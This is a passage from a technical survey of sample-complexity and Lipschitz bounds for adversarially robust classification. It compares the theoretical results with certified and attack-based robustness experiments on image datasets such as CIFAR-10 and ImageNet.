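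Shmalo's proof approximates the functions that the networks compute instead of their weights. Each ReLU unit creases the function along a flat surface, where the slope jumps. Creases on different surfaces cannot cancel, and the slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot jump by more than 2L, so the size of every crease is limited however large the weights are. The argument does not apply to smooth units, which have no creases.

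Isoperimetry excludes inputs whose coordinates have heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as independent Laplace variables, whose density falls like e^(−|x|). The Laplace distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) showed that the rate √(nd/p) extends to suitably scaled log-concave inputs if Q ≤ 61n, where Q is p times a logarithmic factor, plus a term for the confidence level. This condition limits the size of the model. For 50,000 examples, it allows fewer than 790,000 parameters, far below nd.

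For larger models, Peter's bound weakens to order n√d/Q, so it falls to order 1 when Q is about n√d instead of nd. This weakening is unavoidable for some log-concave inputs when Q is at least about 270 million times n.

The assumptions compare as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Result | Inputs | Functions | Order of the bound on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, first bound | Any distribution on the unit ball | Any | n^(1/d) |
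| Wu and colleagues, second bound | Any distribution on the unit ball | p parameters of bounded size | √(n/p) |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Isoperimetry | p parameters of bounded size | √(nd/p) |
| Peter | Log-concave, suitably scaled | p parameters of bounded size, Q ≤ 61n | √(nd/p) |
| Shmalo | Uniform on a sphere, or Gaussian | One hidden layer of m piecewise-linear units | √(n/m) |

### From steepness to robustness

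A large Lipschitz constant does not mean that an adversary will succeed. The constant measures only the function's steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all its training data and still be almost flat on average. As the first section explained, the same classifier labels can also come from scores with different Lipschitz constants.

*The Price of Robustness* therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's label changes. Consider a finite class of classifiers, and let p be the logarithm of its size. Suppose that p is at least n and that no classifier in the class has a low error on fresh inputs. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the classifiers' regions, any classifier in the class that still fits the training data well has an average distance of at most order √(p/(nd)). With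 p near n, this bound is about 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3,072. An average distance of order 1 requires p to be about nd, as in the original law. A second version of the result uses the margin between output scores to cover infinite classes.

Another question is how overfitting affects the loss under attack on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robust generalization "a fantastic open problem", and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies it. If a function with Lipschitz constant L has training error E, an adversary who can move inputs by up to r′ can raise its training loss to at most (√E + Lr′)². Its loss under attack on fresh examples is still at least σ². For an exact fit to coin-toss labels with L = 4 and r′ = 0.1, the training loss under attack is at most 0.16, while the loss on fresh examples is at least 1. A function can therefore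 look robust on its training data only because it fits the noise with a small Lipschitz constant.

More and colleagues report that L must still grow like n^(1/d) in general, but that the order changes with r′ among functions with a low loss under attack. For these functions, their lower bound levels off at (σ − √(σ² − ε))/r′ as n grows. The order changes because this bound is weaker than the one from Wu and colleagues, whose theorem also applies here and shows that the Lipschitz constants of these functions must still grow like n^(1/d).

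### Interpolation under attack

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (January 2026) measures the harm to predictions directly. As in the earlier regression results, the inputs fill the cube and the labels have Gaussian noise. The learner must come within δ of every training label, so δ = 0 means an exact fit.

Without an adversary, an exact fit need not slow the learner down. It can follow a good smooth estimate almost everywhere and jump to the noisy label in a tiny region around each training point, where fresh inputs rarely fall. An adversary can move an input into one of these regions. Compared with the best possible learner, the error under attack gains an extra term, which is the average over inputs of

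E[ max of (|ξᵢ| − δ)² over the training points within reach ],

where ξᵢ is the noise in label i and only points with |ξᵢ| above δ count.

With δ = 0, this term is of order n · r′^d when that product is small. Once r′ reaches about n^(−1/d), the error no longer goes to zero. With more data, the error grows like ln(n · r′^d), and the learner eventually does worse than one that always predicts zero. The paper calls this the curse of sample size. If δ is at least a suitable multiple of √(ln n), the noise rarely exceeds δ, and the best rate is the same as without the fitting requirement.

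For example, suppose d = 10, the noise has variance 1, and an ℓ∞ adversary can move each coordinate by up to 0.1. With 10,000 uniformly spread examples, only about one test input in a thousand has a training point within the adversary's reach. With a billion examples, a typical input has about 100. The largest of 100 noise values is about 2.7 in absolute value, so the adversary can cause a squared error of roughly 7.

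The paper's simulation with 80 examples of the function x³ − x on the interval from −2 to 2 shows the same weakness. An attack of 0.05 raised the median squared error from 0.072 to 0.158 for a local polynomial estimate that did not fit the noise. It raised the error from 0.093 to 0.827 for a method that fitted every label exactly, and from 0.823 to 2.639 for a neural network that fitted every label with the smallest possible weights.

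The paper concludes that deep networks that fit their training data this closely cannot be optimally robust, but this conclusion depends strongly on dimension. For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the critical reach n^(−1/d) is about 0.997, almost the full width of the cube, while the usual ℓ∞ radius is 0.031. If images filled the cube evenly, an adversary limited to 0.031 would almost never find a training image within reach. Photographs do not fill the cube, so the theorem's assumption fails for them.

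## Assumptions on the data that remove the exponential

The packing argument depends on three facts. The input space contains exponentially many points at least 2r apart, some robust classifier fits every labelling of them, and the input distribution can put all its probability on them. An assumption about the data can remove the exponential by ruling out any one of these facts. If the data have low intrinsic dimension, few points fit at that separation. If a flat boundary separates the classes with a margin, most labellings of the points are impossible. If the inputs are Gaussian, they cannot concentrate on the packed points.

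### Low intrinsic dimension

Suppose the inputs lie on a curve of length 3 inside the ten-dimensional cube, with r = 0.1. Neighboring packed points are at least 0.2 apart along the curve, so at most 16 fit, compared with 60 million in the whole cube. For a curve of this length, the limit stays at 16 when the cube has more dimensions.

A low intrinsic dimension k removes the exponential only if the data are low-dimensional at the scale of the gap between the classes, and not just in a tiny neighborhood of each point. A curve has k = 1 however long it is, but a curve of length 12 million can pass through all 60 million grid points, and a distribution on that curve can be as hard to learn as any in the cube.

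The doubling dimension measures this. It is b = log₂ λ, where λ is the smallest number such that λ balls of half the radius can cover any ball in the set. Two half-length intervals cover an interval, so a line has b = 1. In ℓ∞ distance, 2^d half-size cubes cover a cube, so b = d. The long curve has b above 6, because four halvings are enough to put each of the 60 million points in its own ball.

The same halving gives a packing bound. Start with one ball that contains all the data and keep halving until no ball can hold two packed points. The number of balls, and so of points at least 2r apart, is then at most about

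(diameter / r)^b.

Gottlieb and colleagues use this to show that functions with Lipschitz constant L can shatter at most (L · diameter)^b points with margin 1. With L = 10, diameter 1 and b = 2, the bound is 100 points, regardless of the number of coordinates. Their 1/n rate for clean error therefore applies once n exceeds the order of (L · diameter)^b, while an older analysis of nearest neighbours gave only n^(−1/(b+1)). The required sample size is still exponential in b, because for any n well below (L + 1)^b, nearest neighbours fails on some distribution.

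Photographs contain noise in every pixel, so at best they lie near a low-dimensional set. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction*, allow for this. Let η be the average distance from the training inputs to matching points in a set of doubling dimension b. If the data have diameter 1, the Rademacher complexity of the Lipschitz functions is at most of order

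L · (n^(−1/(b+1)) + η).

The second term comes from the Lipschitz condition, and more data does not reduce it. If L = 1/r and r is the common ℓ2 radius of 36/255, noise of one brightness step in each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image makes Lη about 1.5. The complexity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless at this noise level. For linear functions, the corresponding noise term does shrink as n grows.

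### An adversary who leaves the data set

Li and colleagues give bounds on network size for data on a k-dimensional manifold, a smooth surface with k coordinates. For suitably regular manifolds and an ℓ∞ adversary with reach r′, a ReLU network with about

(√d / (r − r′))^K

parameters can have zero robust error, where K is of order k · log d. For fixed k this grows faster than any polynomial in d, but much more slowly than an exponential. In the worst case, at least about (√(k/d) / 2r)^(k/2) parameters are necessary, so the growth with k is also exponential. With d = 3,072, k = 28 and r = 8/255, the lower bound is only about 360 parameters, leaving out constants, while the upper bound has hundreds of digits.

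The upper bound assumes that the adversary can only move an input to another point on the manifold, but a real adversary can change any pixel. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the set of points the adversary can reach has the full d dimensions even when the data have only k. A robust classifier has to be correct on this whole set, and the learner sees no examples from most of it.

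Even so, the number of examples need not grow exponentially with d. The nearest-neighbour proof for the cube uses the triangle inequality to show that the rule resists every perturbation of length r′ if a training example of the right class lies within 2(r − r′) of the test input. The training examples therefore only need to cover the data, not everything the adversary can reach. If N balls of radius r − r′ cover the data, about N/(eε) examples are enough for a robust error of ε. With b = 2, diameter 1, r = 0.1 and r′ = 0.05, N is at most 1,600, and about 59,000 examples give a robust error of 1% in any number of coordinates. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's sampling conditions for nearest neighbours also depend on k, not d.

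Network size does not have to grow exponentially with d either, at least when r′ is below r/2. Li and colleagues showed that about N · d parameters are enough to fit N training examples robustly. We can apply this result to N points chosen so that every input lies within a small distance t of one of them, instead of to a training set. A network that is robust at radius r′ + t around these points is also robust at radius r′ around every input. N is exponential in the intrinsic dimension, but for a given N the number of parameters grows only linearly with d, up to logarithmic factors.

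Other learners can do much worse off the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that adversarial training is sample-inefficient if all we know is that the classifier is right within r′ of each training example. For example, let the data lie on a flat surface and let the adversary move a test input x by r′ at right angles to it. The new point is

√(r′² + |x − z|²)

from a training example z, which is more than r′ unless x and z coincide. However many examples the learner has, the guarantee does not cover this point. Training on larger balls, with radius close to r, solves the problem once every test input has a training example of its class within about r − r′.

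Ordinary training also leaves networks vulnerable to perturbations in these directions. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence on low-dimensional clusters in a higher-dimensional space. Each cluster has its own small random shift in all directions. Within a cluster, the data barely vary in the extra directions, so during training the weights on those directions act like added constants. An adversary can use these weights to change the output. As the number of extra directions grows, clean accuracy stays high, but the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change the network's prediction shrinks toward zero. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that adversarial images of letters and digits leave the data manifold almost at right angles.

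### A flat boundary with room to spare

Suppose a flat boundary separates the classes and every input is at least γ from the boundary in ℓ2 distance. For simplicity, suppose also that the boundary passes through the origin and all inputs lie within Δ of the origin. Most labellings of a large set of points are then impossible.

To see why, take M points x₁, …, x_M and give them coin-toss labels y₁, …, y_M. The squared length of the sum

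y₁x₁ + … + y_Mx_M

is at most MΔ² on average, because the cross terms cancel. For some labelling, the sum therefore has length at most √M · Δ. If a flat boundary separates that labelling with margin γ, each term extends at least γ in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so the sum has length at least Mγ. Hence M ≤ (Δ/γ)². If Δ is ten times γ, flat boundaries with this margin can shatter at most 100 points, whatever the dimension.

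Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, extend this kind of bound to robust error. They replace each input with the ball of points that the adversary can reach and require a flat boundary to stay at least γ away from all of these balls. In ℓ2, this means the original inputs have margin r + γ, where r is now the adversary's reach. The expected robust error is then at most of order

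Δ² / (γ²n),

where Δ is the diameter of the enlarged data.

The learner is a version of the perceptron, which adjusts a weight vector w one example at a time. For each example, it finds the point z within the adversary's reach where w does worst, which has a simple formula because the boundary is flat. If w gives z the wrong label, the learner adds y · z to w. Each update increases the component of w along the ideal direction by at least γ, but increases the squared length of w by at most Δ². Since the component cannot exceed the length, mγ ≤ √m · Δ after m updates, so there can be at most (Δ/γ)² updates. If we stop at a randomly chosen example out of n, the chance that the current classifier fails on it is at most (Δ/γ)²/n. With Δ = 10γ, 10,000 examples are enough for an expected robust error of 1%.

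The formula does not contain d, but the diameter may depend on it. The cube [0,1]^d has ℓ2 diameter √d, so for inputs that spread across the cube the bound becomes d/(γ²n), which is linear in d rather than exponential.

When the boundary has no slack (γ = 0), the sample complexity depends on d again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a distribution on which the learner's robust error is at least of order d/n, even though the distribution's ordinary margin is a constant fraction of its diameter. Learning an accurate classifier for the same data takes a number of examples that doesn't depend on d. When only one boundary is robust, the learner has to see examples near the edges of both classes to find it, and the number of such examples grows with d. Robustness here increases the sample complexity by a factor of d, which is still within the worst-case rate of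 Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem.

The same algorithm works for kernel classifiers, which apply a linear rule to transformed inputs, if the margin and diameter are measured on the transformed data. A transformation cannot make arbitrary labels easy to learn, because the shattering bound still applies to the transformed data. If every labelling of M points has margin γ, then (Δ/γ)² is at least M.

### Why packing fails for Gaussian inputs

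Let the d coordinates of an input now be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Exponentially many separated points still exist, and every labelling of them still has a Lipschitz function that fits it. But the inputs almost never fall near those points.

The packing argument uses cones of height 1 and slope 1 around points at least 2 apart in ℓ2 distance. The function exceeds 1/2 in absolute value only in the inner half of each cone's base, which is a ball of radius 1/2. Halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2^d, and for a ball of radius 1 it divides the Gaussian probability by at least 2^d/1.5. Since the bases do not overlap, the inner halves together have probability at most 1.5/2^d, which is about 0.15% for d = 10, however many cones there are. A similar calculation shows that a learner that always predicts zero has an average error of at most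 1.65/(d + 1), or about 0.0005 for d = 3,072. A learner therefore gains almost nothing by knowing the cones' labels, even though there can be exponentially many of them.

The low-degree polynomials mentioned earlier approximate all Lipschitz functions on average, not only cones. Any function f with a finite average square under the Gaussian distribution is a sum of uncorrelated polynomial parts f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, where f_j has degree j. The average squared slope of f is the sum over j of j times the average square of f_j. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, this sum is at most 1, so the parts of degree above m have a total average square of at most 1/(m + 1). Dropping them leaves a polynomial of degree at most m with a root-mean-square error of at most 1/√(m + 1).

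Degree 99 is therefore enough for an error of 0.1. The number of coefficients is then polynomial in d, but the power is high. There are about 43 trillion coefficients for d = 10 and about 10^190 for d = 3,072.

### A learner that returns a Lipschitz function

Accuracy on average still leaves rare steep places for an adversary to find. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning II*, published in November, remove this weakness. Their learner sees Gaussian inputs labelled with the values of an unknown function with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L ≥ 1. It returns a function that has Lipschitz constant at most L everywhere and an average error of at most ε. The number of examples, the running time and the size of the output are all at most

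(d + 1)^poly(L/ε),

where poly stands for some fixed polynomial.

The learner chooses a polynomial with low training error and a limit on how far its slope exceeds 1 (after rescaling the labels so that L = 1). More precisely, it limits the average of

max(0, |∇p(x)| − 1)²,

where |∇p(x)| is the steepest slope of the polynomial p at x. This constraint is convex in the coefficients, so standard optimization methods can handle it.

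We can show that a suitable polynomial exists by smoothing f. We replace f(x) with the average of f over noisy copies of x, each made by shrinking x slightly toward the origin and adding a little Gaussian noise. For a smoothing time t, this changes f by at most √t in root mean square and doesn't raise its Lipschitz constant. It also multiplies the part of degree j by e^(−tj), so the high-degree parts almost vanish. If we then drop everything above degree m, the average squared excess slope is at most e^(−2t(m+1)).

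The chosen polynomial can still be too steep in rare places, so the learner smooths it again and cuts off extreme values. Lange and colleagues prove that the result agrees with some exactly Lipschitz function except on a set of tiny probability. Computing that function directly would require searching the whole space, so the learner instead evaluates the smoothed polynomial at many random points near each input. For every threshold a, it adds a penalty to a if fewer than half of the values are at or below a, and it returns the smallest total. On a function that is already Lipschitz, this amounts to taking the median of nearby values. Final smoothing and rescaling remove the remaining sampling error.

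The repair requires a high-degree polynomial because the vote magnifies small errors. In the proof, the average squared excess slope has to be below e^(−4/ε⁴), which is e^(−40,000) for ε = 0.1. Ignoring constants, this raises the degree to about 1/ε⁶, or a million for the same ε, even if the labels all lie between −1 and 1.

In return, the Lipschitz output gives a bound on robust error. Suppose the sign of the true function g is the correct class. An adversary with reach r′ changes the learned score by at most Lr′. Where |g| is at least 2Lr′, the adversary succeeds only if the learned score was already off by at least Lr′. By Markov's inequality, the score is off by that much on at most a fraction ε/(Lr′) of inputs. The robust error is therefore at most ε/(Lr′) plus the probability that |g| is below 2Lr′.

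### Learning robust classifiers under Gaussian inputs

The training labels in that result are values of a score, while a classifier's training examples contain only classes. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) cover the case of class labels in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. They assume that for some K ≥ 1, the probability that an input lies within ℓ2 distance t of the classification boundary is at most K · t for every t, where K measures how much boundary there is.

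Gaussian inputs cannot be r-separated, because they can fall anywhere, including next to the boundary. If the two classes are equally common, at least 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, and a flat boundary through the origin achieves this minimum. The goal is therefore to make the robust error small rather than zero.

For a chosen radius r, the learner returns a classifier whose predictions an adversary can change on at most a fraction of order K · r of inputs. Its clean error is within ε of the best possible for boundary measure K, even if some labels are wrong. The running time is

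d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴),

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. When K · r is at most of order ε, the first term dominates. The running time then matches, up to logarithms in the exponent, a lower bound for algorithms that use only statistical averages and do not have to be robust at all. In this range, robustness adds almost nothing to the known cost of learning.

The learner fits a polynomial with values near 0 and 1 and rounds it at a random threshold. An adversary can change the answer at x only if the threshold falls between the polynomial's smallest and largest values within distance r of x. The gap between these values must therefore be small on average, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. Limiting the Lipschitz constant instead would not work, because the polynomial must rise steeply from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

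Lange and colleagues solve this with an extra coordinate, an idea they credit to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They fit a polynomial Q(x, a), where Q(x, 0) is the prediction, and require that

|∇ₓQ| ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Moving x by some distance can then raise Q by no more than increasing a by the same distance does, so Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r) bound every prediction within r of x from below and above. The learner keeps the average gap between these bounds small, which is a convex constraint. In practice, it allows tiny violations of the slope condition and smooths the result, as in the Lipschitz problem.

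The running time depends on how large the decision boundaries of the classifiers in the class can be. The table uses the general running time d^Õ(K²/ε⁴), which holds for every useful radius.

| Class of classifiers | Order of K | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Inside or outside a ball | 1 | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
| Intersections of m half-spaces | √(log m) | d^Õ(log m/ε⁴) |
| Any combination of m half-spaces | m | d^Õ(m²/ε⁴) |
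| Convex sets | d^(1/4) | d^Õ(√d/ε⁴) |

For convex sets, the running time is still exponential in √d, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A known lower bound for algorithms based on statistical averages also grows exponentially with √d, so no algorithm of this type can avoid exponential growth in √d.

Limiting the amount of boundary does not remove the exponential without the Gaussian assumption. On r-separated data, the distance classifier has no inputs within distance r of its boundary, so K is at most 1/r. Lange and colleagues note that a learner may still need exponentially many examples if the inputs are uniform over exponentially many well-separated points. This is the packing argument again, which only the Gaussian assumption rules out.

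### Which assumption fits images

Photographs are far from Gaussian. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in standard image datasets are almost completely separated, whereas Gaussian inputs with two equally common classes cannot be separated. Prach and Lampert found that as the dataset grows, the distance to the nearest training image shrinks about as fast as it would in 28 dimensions. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians, nearly all pairs of images would be about the same distance apart, so this distance would hardly shrink.

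A linear margin is easy to check. A linear classifier can fit arbitrary labels on up to about 2d points, or roughly 6,000 for CIFAR-10, so a perfect linear fit to 50,000 images would be evidence of structure. For robustness, the margin on raw pixels must also exceed the adversary's perturbation radius r′. For a network, we can test the margin in the last hidden layer. If the map from pixels to that layer has Lipschitz constant c, the margin there must exceed c · r′ to guarantee robustness. A large margin in that layer would show that the final linear step is easy to learn, but the network also needs data to learn the earlier layers.

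Low intrinsic dimension is the most plausible of the three assumptions for images. Haldar and colleagues' comparison of methods gives estimates between 9 and about 32 for CIFAR-10. But with an intrinsic dimension of b = 28 and r = 8/255 in ℓ∞, the bound (diameter/r)^b still allows about 10^42 independently labelled points. This is far smaller than the 3,700-digit number for the full cube, but far too large to explain how networks learn from 50,000 images.

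The estimates also describe the data at the distances between existing images, which may be much larger than the gap scale 2r. A more direct test is to count how many images we can choose with every pair at least 2r apart, and see how this count grows with the dataset. If the count levels off, the packing number is small enough to estimate from the sample. If nearly every new image raises the count, the sample is too sparse to estimate the packing number at that scale. For nearest neighbours, the relevant measurement is the share of test images with a training image of the same class within 2(r − r′).

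Neither measurement would test whether the labels of separated images can vary independently, as the packing bound requires. We could test this by hiding the labels of whole regions of the data, each more than 2r across, and checking whether a learner can still predict them. If the labels were independent, its accuracy there would be no better than chance.

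## What experiments on images show

The packing bound describes the hardest labellings that separation allows. Standard image datasets are also separated, so we can ask how close they come to this worst case.

### Separation in four datasets

Yang and colleagues measured the gap between classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection). For every training and test image, they searched for the closest training image with a different label. The smallest ℓ∞ distances were as follows.

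| Dataset | Between training images of different classes | From a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack radius | Training gap divided by radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

The gap must be more than twice the attack radius, and in all four datasets it is at least three times the radius. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training examples, two of which are the same image with different labels and one of which is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

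If we build the distance classifier from all the remaining images, it makes no error on any of them at these radii. But to build it we need the labels of the test images, which a learner doesn't have.

A dataset can be well separated and still impossible to learn from, as random noise shows. Suppose we draw 50,000 images whose 3,072 values are uniform between 0 and 1, and toss a coin for each label. The probability that two such images lie within 0.9 of each other is about 4 in 100 trillion, so almost certainly none of the 1.25 billion pairs would be that close. This sample is better separated than any of the four datasets, and a robust classifier for it exists, but no learner can predict the label of a new noise image better than chance.

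The gap is also measured only between sampled images of different classes, so adding images can shrink it but never widen it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the full classes may be closer together than the samples, but they argue that such close pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets.

### The worst case and actual accuracy

If the gap of 0.212 held for all images that could belong to CIFAR-10, five brightness levels per coordinate would be far enough apart, so the cube would contain at least 5^3,072 points that could have independent labels. This number has 2,148 digits, compared with 3,700 for the count based on the attack radius, so the wider gap reduces the count but makes no practical difference.

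Ordinary networks reach 94% clean accuracy, so the labels are not random, and robust networks also score far above chance. The bound applies equally to clean and robust error, so it cannot explain why clean error is so much lower than robust error on the same images. To study that gap, we need to vary the amount of real data.

### Doubling the training set

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Some were convolutional networks, which apply the same operation to every small patch of an image, and others were plain networks with eight fully connected layers. When they reduced the training set by a factor of k, they made k times as many passes over it, so every network received the same amount of computation.

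Certified robust accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training examples, except at the low and high ends. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. On CIFAR-100, accuracy barely rose at first, because a network trained on very little data stays near chance. On MNIST, it leveled off near 100%. More computation on a fixed training set helped much less, and its benefit faded.

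With enough training, the convolutional networks were no better than the fully connected ones. This is surprising because convolution greatly helps ordinary image classification.

The networks could easily fit their training data. Without data augmentation and with a loss that required a large margin, the fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set even at radius 1, seven times the usual radius. Its accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius. Two images with different labels and certified radii of 1 must be at least 2 apart in ℓ2 distance, so the training result also shows that almost all pairs of training images with different labels are at least that far apart. Prach and Lampert caution that a network large enough to fit 50,000 images may still be too small for the full distribution.

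The architecture did not prevent accurate classification either. A 1-Lipschitz design reached 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy with one setting of the loss, and 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy with another.

Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance, but later work shows that network design is also important. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached 73.2% certified accuracy at the same radius with the original 50,000 images. That is 11 points above Prach and Lampert's best result on those images, or as much as two doublings of the data would add.

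### Large and small directions in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert also looked in real images for a counterpart to the hypercube, where a tiny coordinate reveals the label and the large ones are hard to learn from. They used principal components, which are axes ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of each image's components, then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the result.

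| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, training images | Certified accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can still classify 85% of test images correctly from them. Even the last 1,024 components, with 0.02% of the variance, are enough to classify 39% correctly. A robust classifier cannot use such small signals, because an adversary can erase them.

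The fourth row comes closest to the hypercube. Without the middle components, clean accuracy is still 86%, but certified accuracy falls to 35%. A 1-Lipschitz network can memorise the training images from the 16 largest components alone, reaching 97% certified training accuracy without augmentation, but these components are much less useful for classifying new images.

But Prach and Lampert had to remove the middle components to get this result. In the second row, which includes them, certified accuracy is 61%, almost the same as with the full images. Unlike the hypercube, CIFAR-10 therefore has features that are both large enough to survive an attack and learnable from 50,000 examples. Even the 16 largest components alone give 31% certified accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

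The experiment also doesn't measure how many images a robust learner would need, since every row uses the same training set. Repeating it on subsets of that set would show whether doubling the number of images still adds several points when the middle components are missing.

The learning curves also have different shapes. On a hypercube with M patterns, the robust accuracy of a learner that memorises and guesses stays close to 50% until n is about M/10, then climbs from 55% to 95% in fewer than five doublings of n. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy takes about ten doublings to rise from chance to 62%, at 5 points per doubling. One explanation is that photographs vary in difficulty, so some need few similar examples and others need many.

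### Logarithmic gains and theoretical rates

Prach and Lampert offer two possible reasons for the steady gain per doubling. One is that the answer at a test image may depend only on a fixed number of training images, such as its nearest neighbours. The nth training image then has a chance of order 1/n of being among them. These chances add up to about ln 2 between n and 2n, whatever n is, so each doubling brings about the same number of useful new examples on average.

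The other explanation uses the distance to the nearest training image, which shrinks like n^(−1/k), where k is the intrinsic dimension. When ln n is much smaller than k, this factor is close to 1 − (ln n)/k, a straight line in ln n. For CIFAR-10, k is about 28 and ln n is 10.8 at the full 50,000 images, so the straight line is only a rough approximation. Doubling the data brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer, and it is not obvious why that should produce a 5-point gain.

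To compare this with the theory, we can start from a certified error of 38% and calculate how one doubling would change it at each rate.

| Rate | Error after one doubling |
|---|---|
| 1/n, as for a class of fixed VC dimension | 19% |
| Observed on CIFAR-10 | about 33% |
| n^(−1/28), using the intrinsic dimension | 37.1% |
| n^(−1/3,072), using the input dimension | 37.99% |

CIFAR-10 is much easier than the last two rates would suggest and harder than the first would suggest. None of these rates had to match CIFAR-10, because they come from bounds for worst-case distributions. The 1/n rate guarantees nothing until n exceeds the VC dimension or packing number.

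The logarithmic trend itself must end somewhere. If it continued, certified accuracy would reach 100% at about 10 million images.

### The best results so far

LipNeXt, a 1-Lipschitz network with up to two billion parameters, has the best certified results on these benchmarks. The usual reference for accuracy under attack is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench categories, and the newest model dated from 2024.

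| Dataset | Norm and radius | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | Certified, Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | AutoAttack, Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | AutoAttack, Bunzel |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | Certified, Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | Certified, Hu and colleagues |
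| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | AutoAttack, Bunzel |

In the first two rows, the model tested with AutoAttack has higher robust accuracy than the certified model, even though its perturbation radius is 3.5 times as large. AutoAttack can miss successful perturbations, so its figures are upper limits on true robust accuracy, while certified figures are lower limits. Some of the difference probably also comes from requiring the certified network to have a provably small Lipschitz constant. Low certified accuracy therefore does not directly measure how much data robustness needs.

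Robust models also lose clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the ten most robust models in each ℓ∞ category fell short of the best ordinary classifier by an average of about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100. Weaker architectures account for part of this gap. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, all the robust models in these categories lose an average of 8 points on CIFAR-10, 9 on ImageNet and 17 on CIFAR-100.

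### What generated images add

Many of the best robust models train on artificial images as well as real ones. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) generated extra images with models trained only on the original training set and obtained large gains in robust accuracy. Even unrealistic images drawn from a Gaussian distribution helped.

These gains are consistent with the lower bounds, because a generator trained only on the 50,000 training images and the classifier trained on its output together form a single learner with 50,000 examples. The improvement shows that earlier learners had not made full use of those examples.

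*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) suggests that generated images act partly as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training set too closely. Dropout is a standard regulariser that switches off random units during training. In the paper's tests, removing it from one network lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4% with the original data alone, but raised it from 41.3% to 41.8% with generated images added. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) proposes that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so training can focus on making the boundary robust. Training on generated images alone made the results worse.

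Hu and colleagues trained a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images.

| Training data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Original and generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| Gain in points | 3.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 11.6 |

In every column, the generated images removed between 20% and 23% of the errors, so in relative terms clean accuracy benefited about as much as robust accuracy. The absolute gain grows with the radius because there are more errors to remove at larger radii.

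Some of this gain may come from outside information. Hu and colleagues used images from the 2023 *Recipe* paper, which, according to Prach and Lampert, filtered them with a model trained on 940 million other images.

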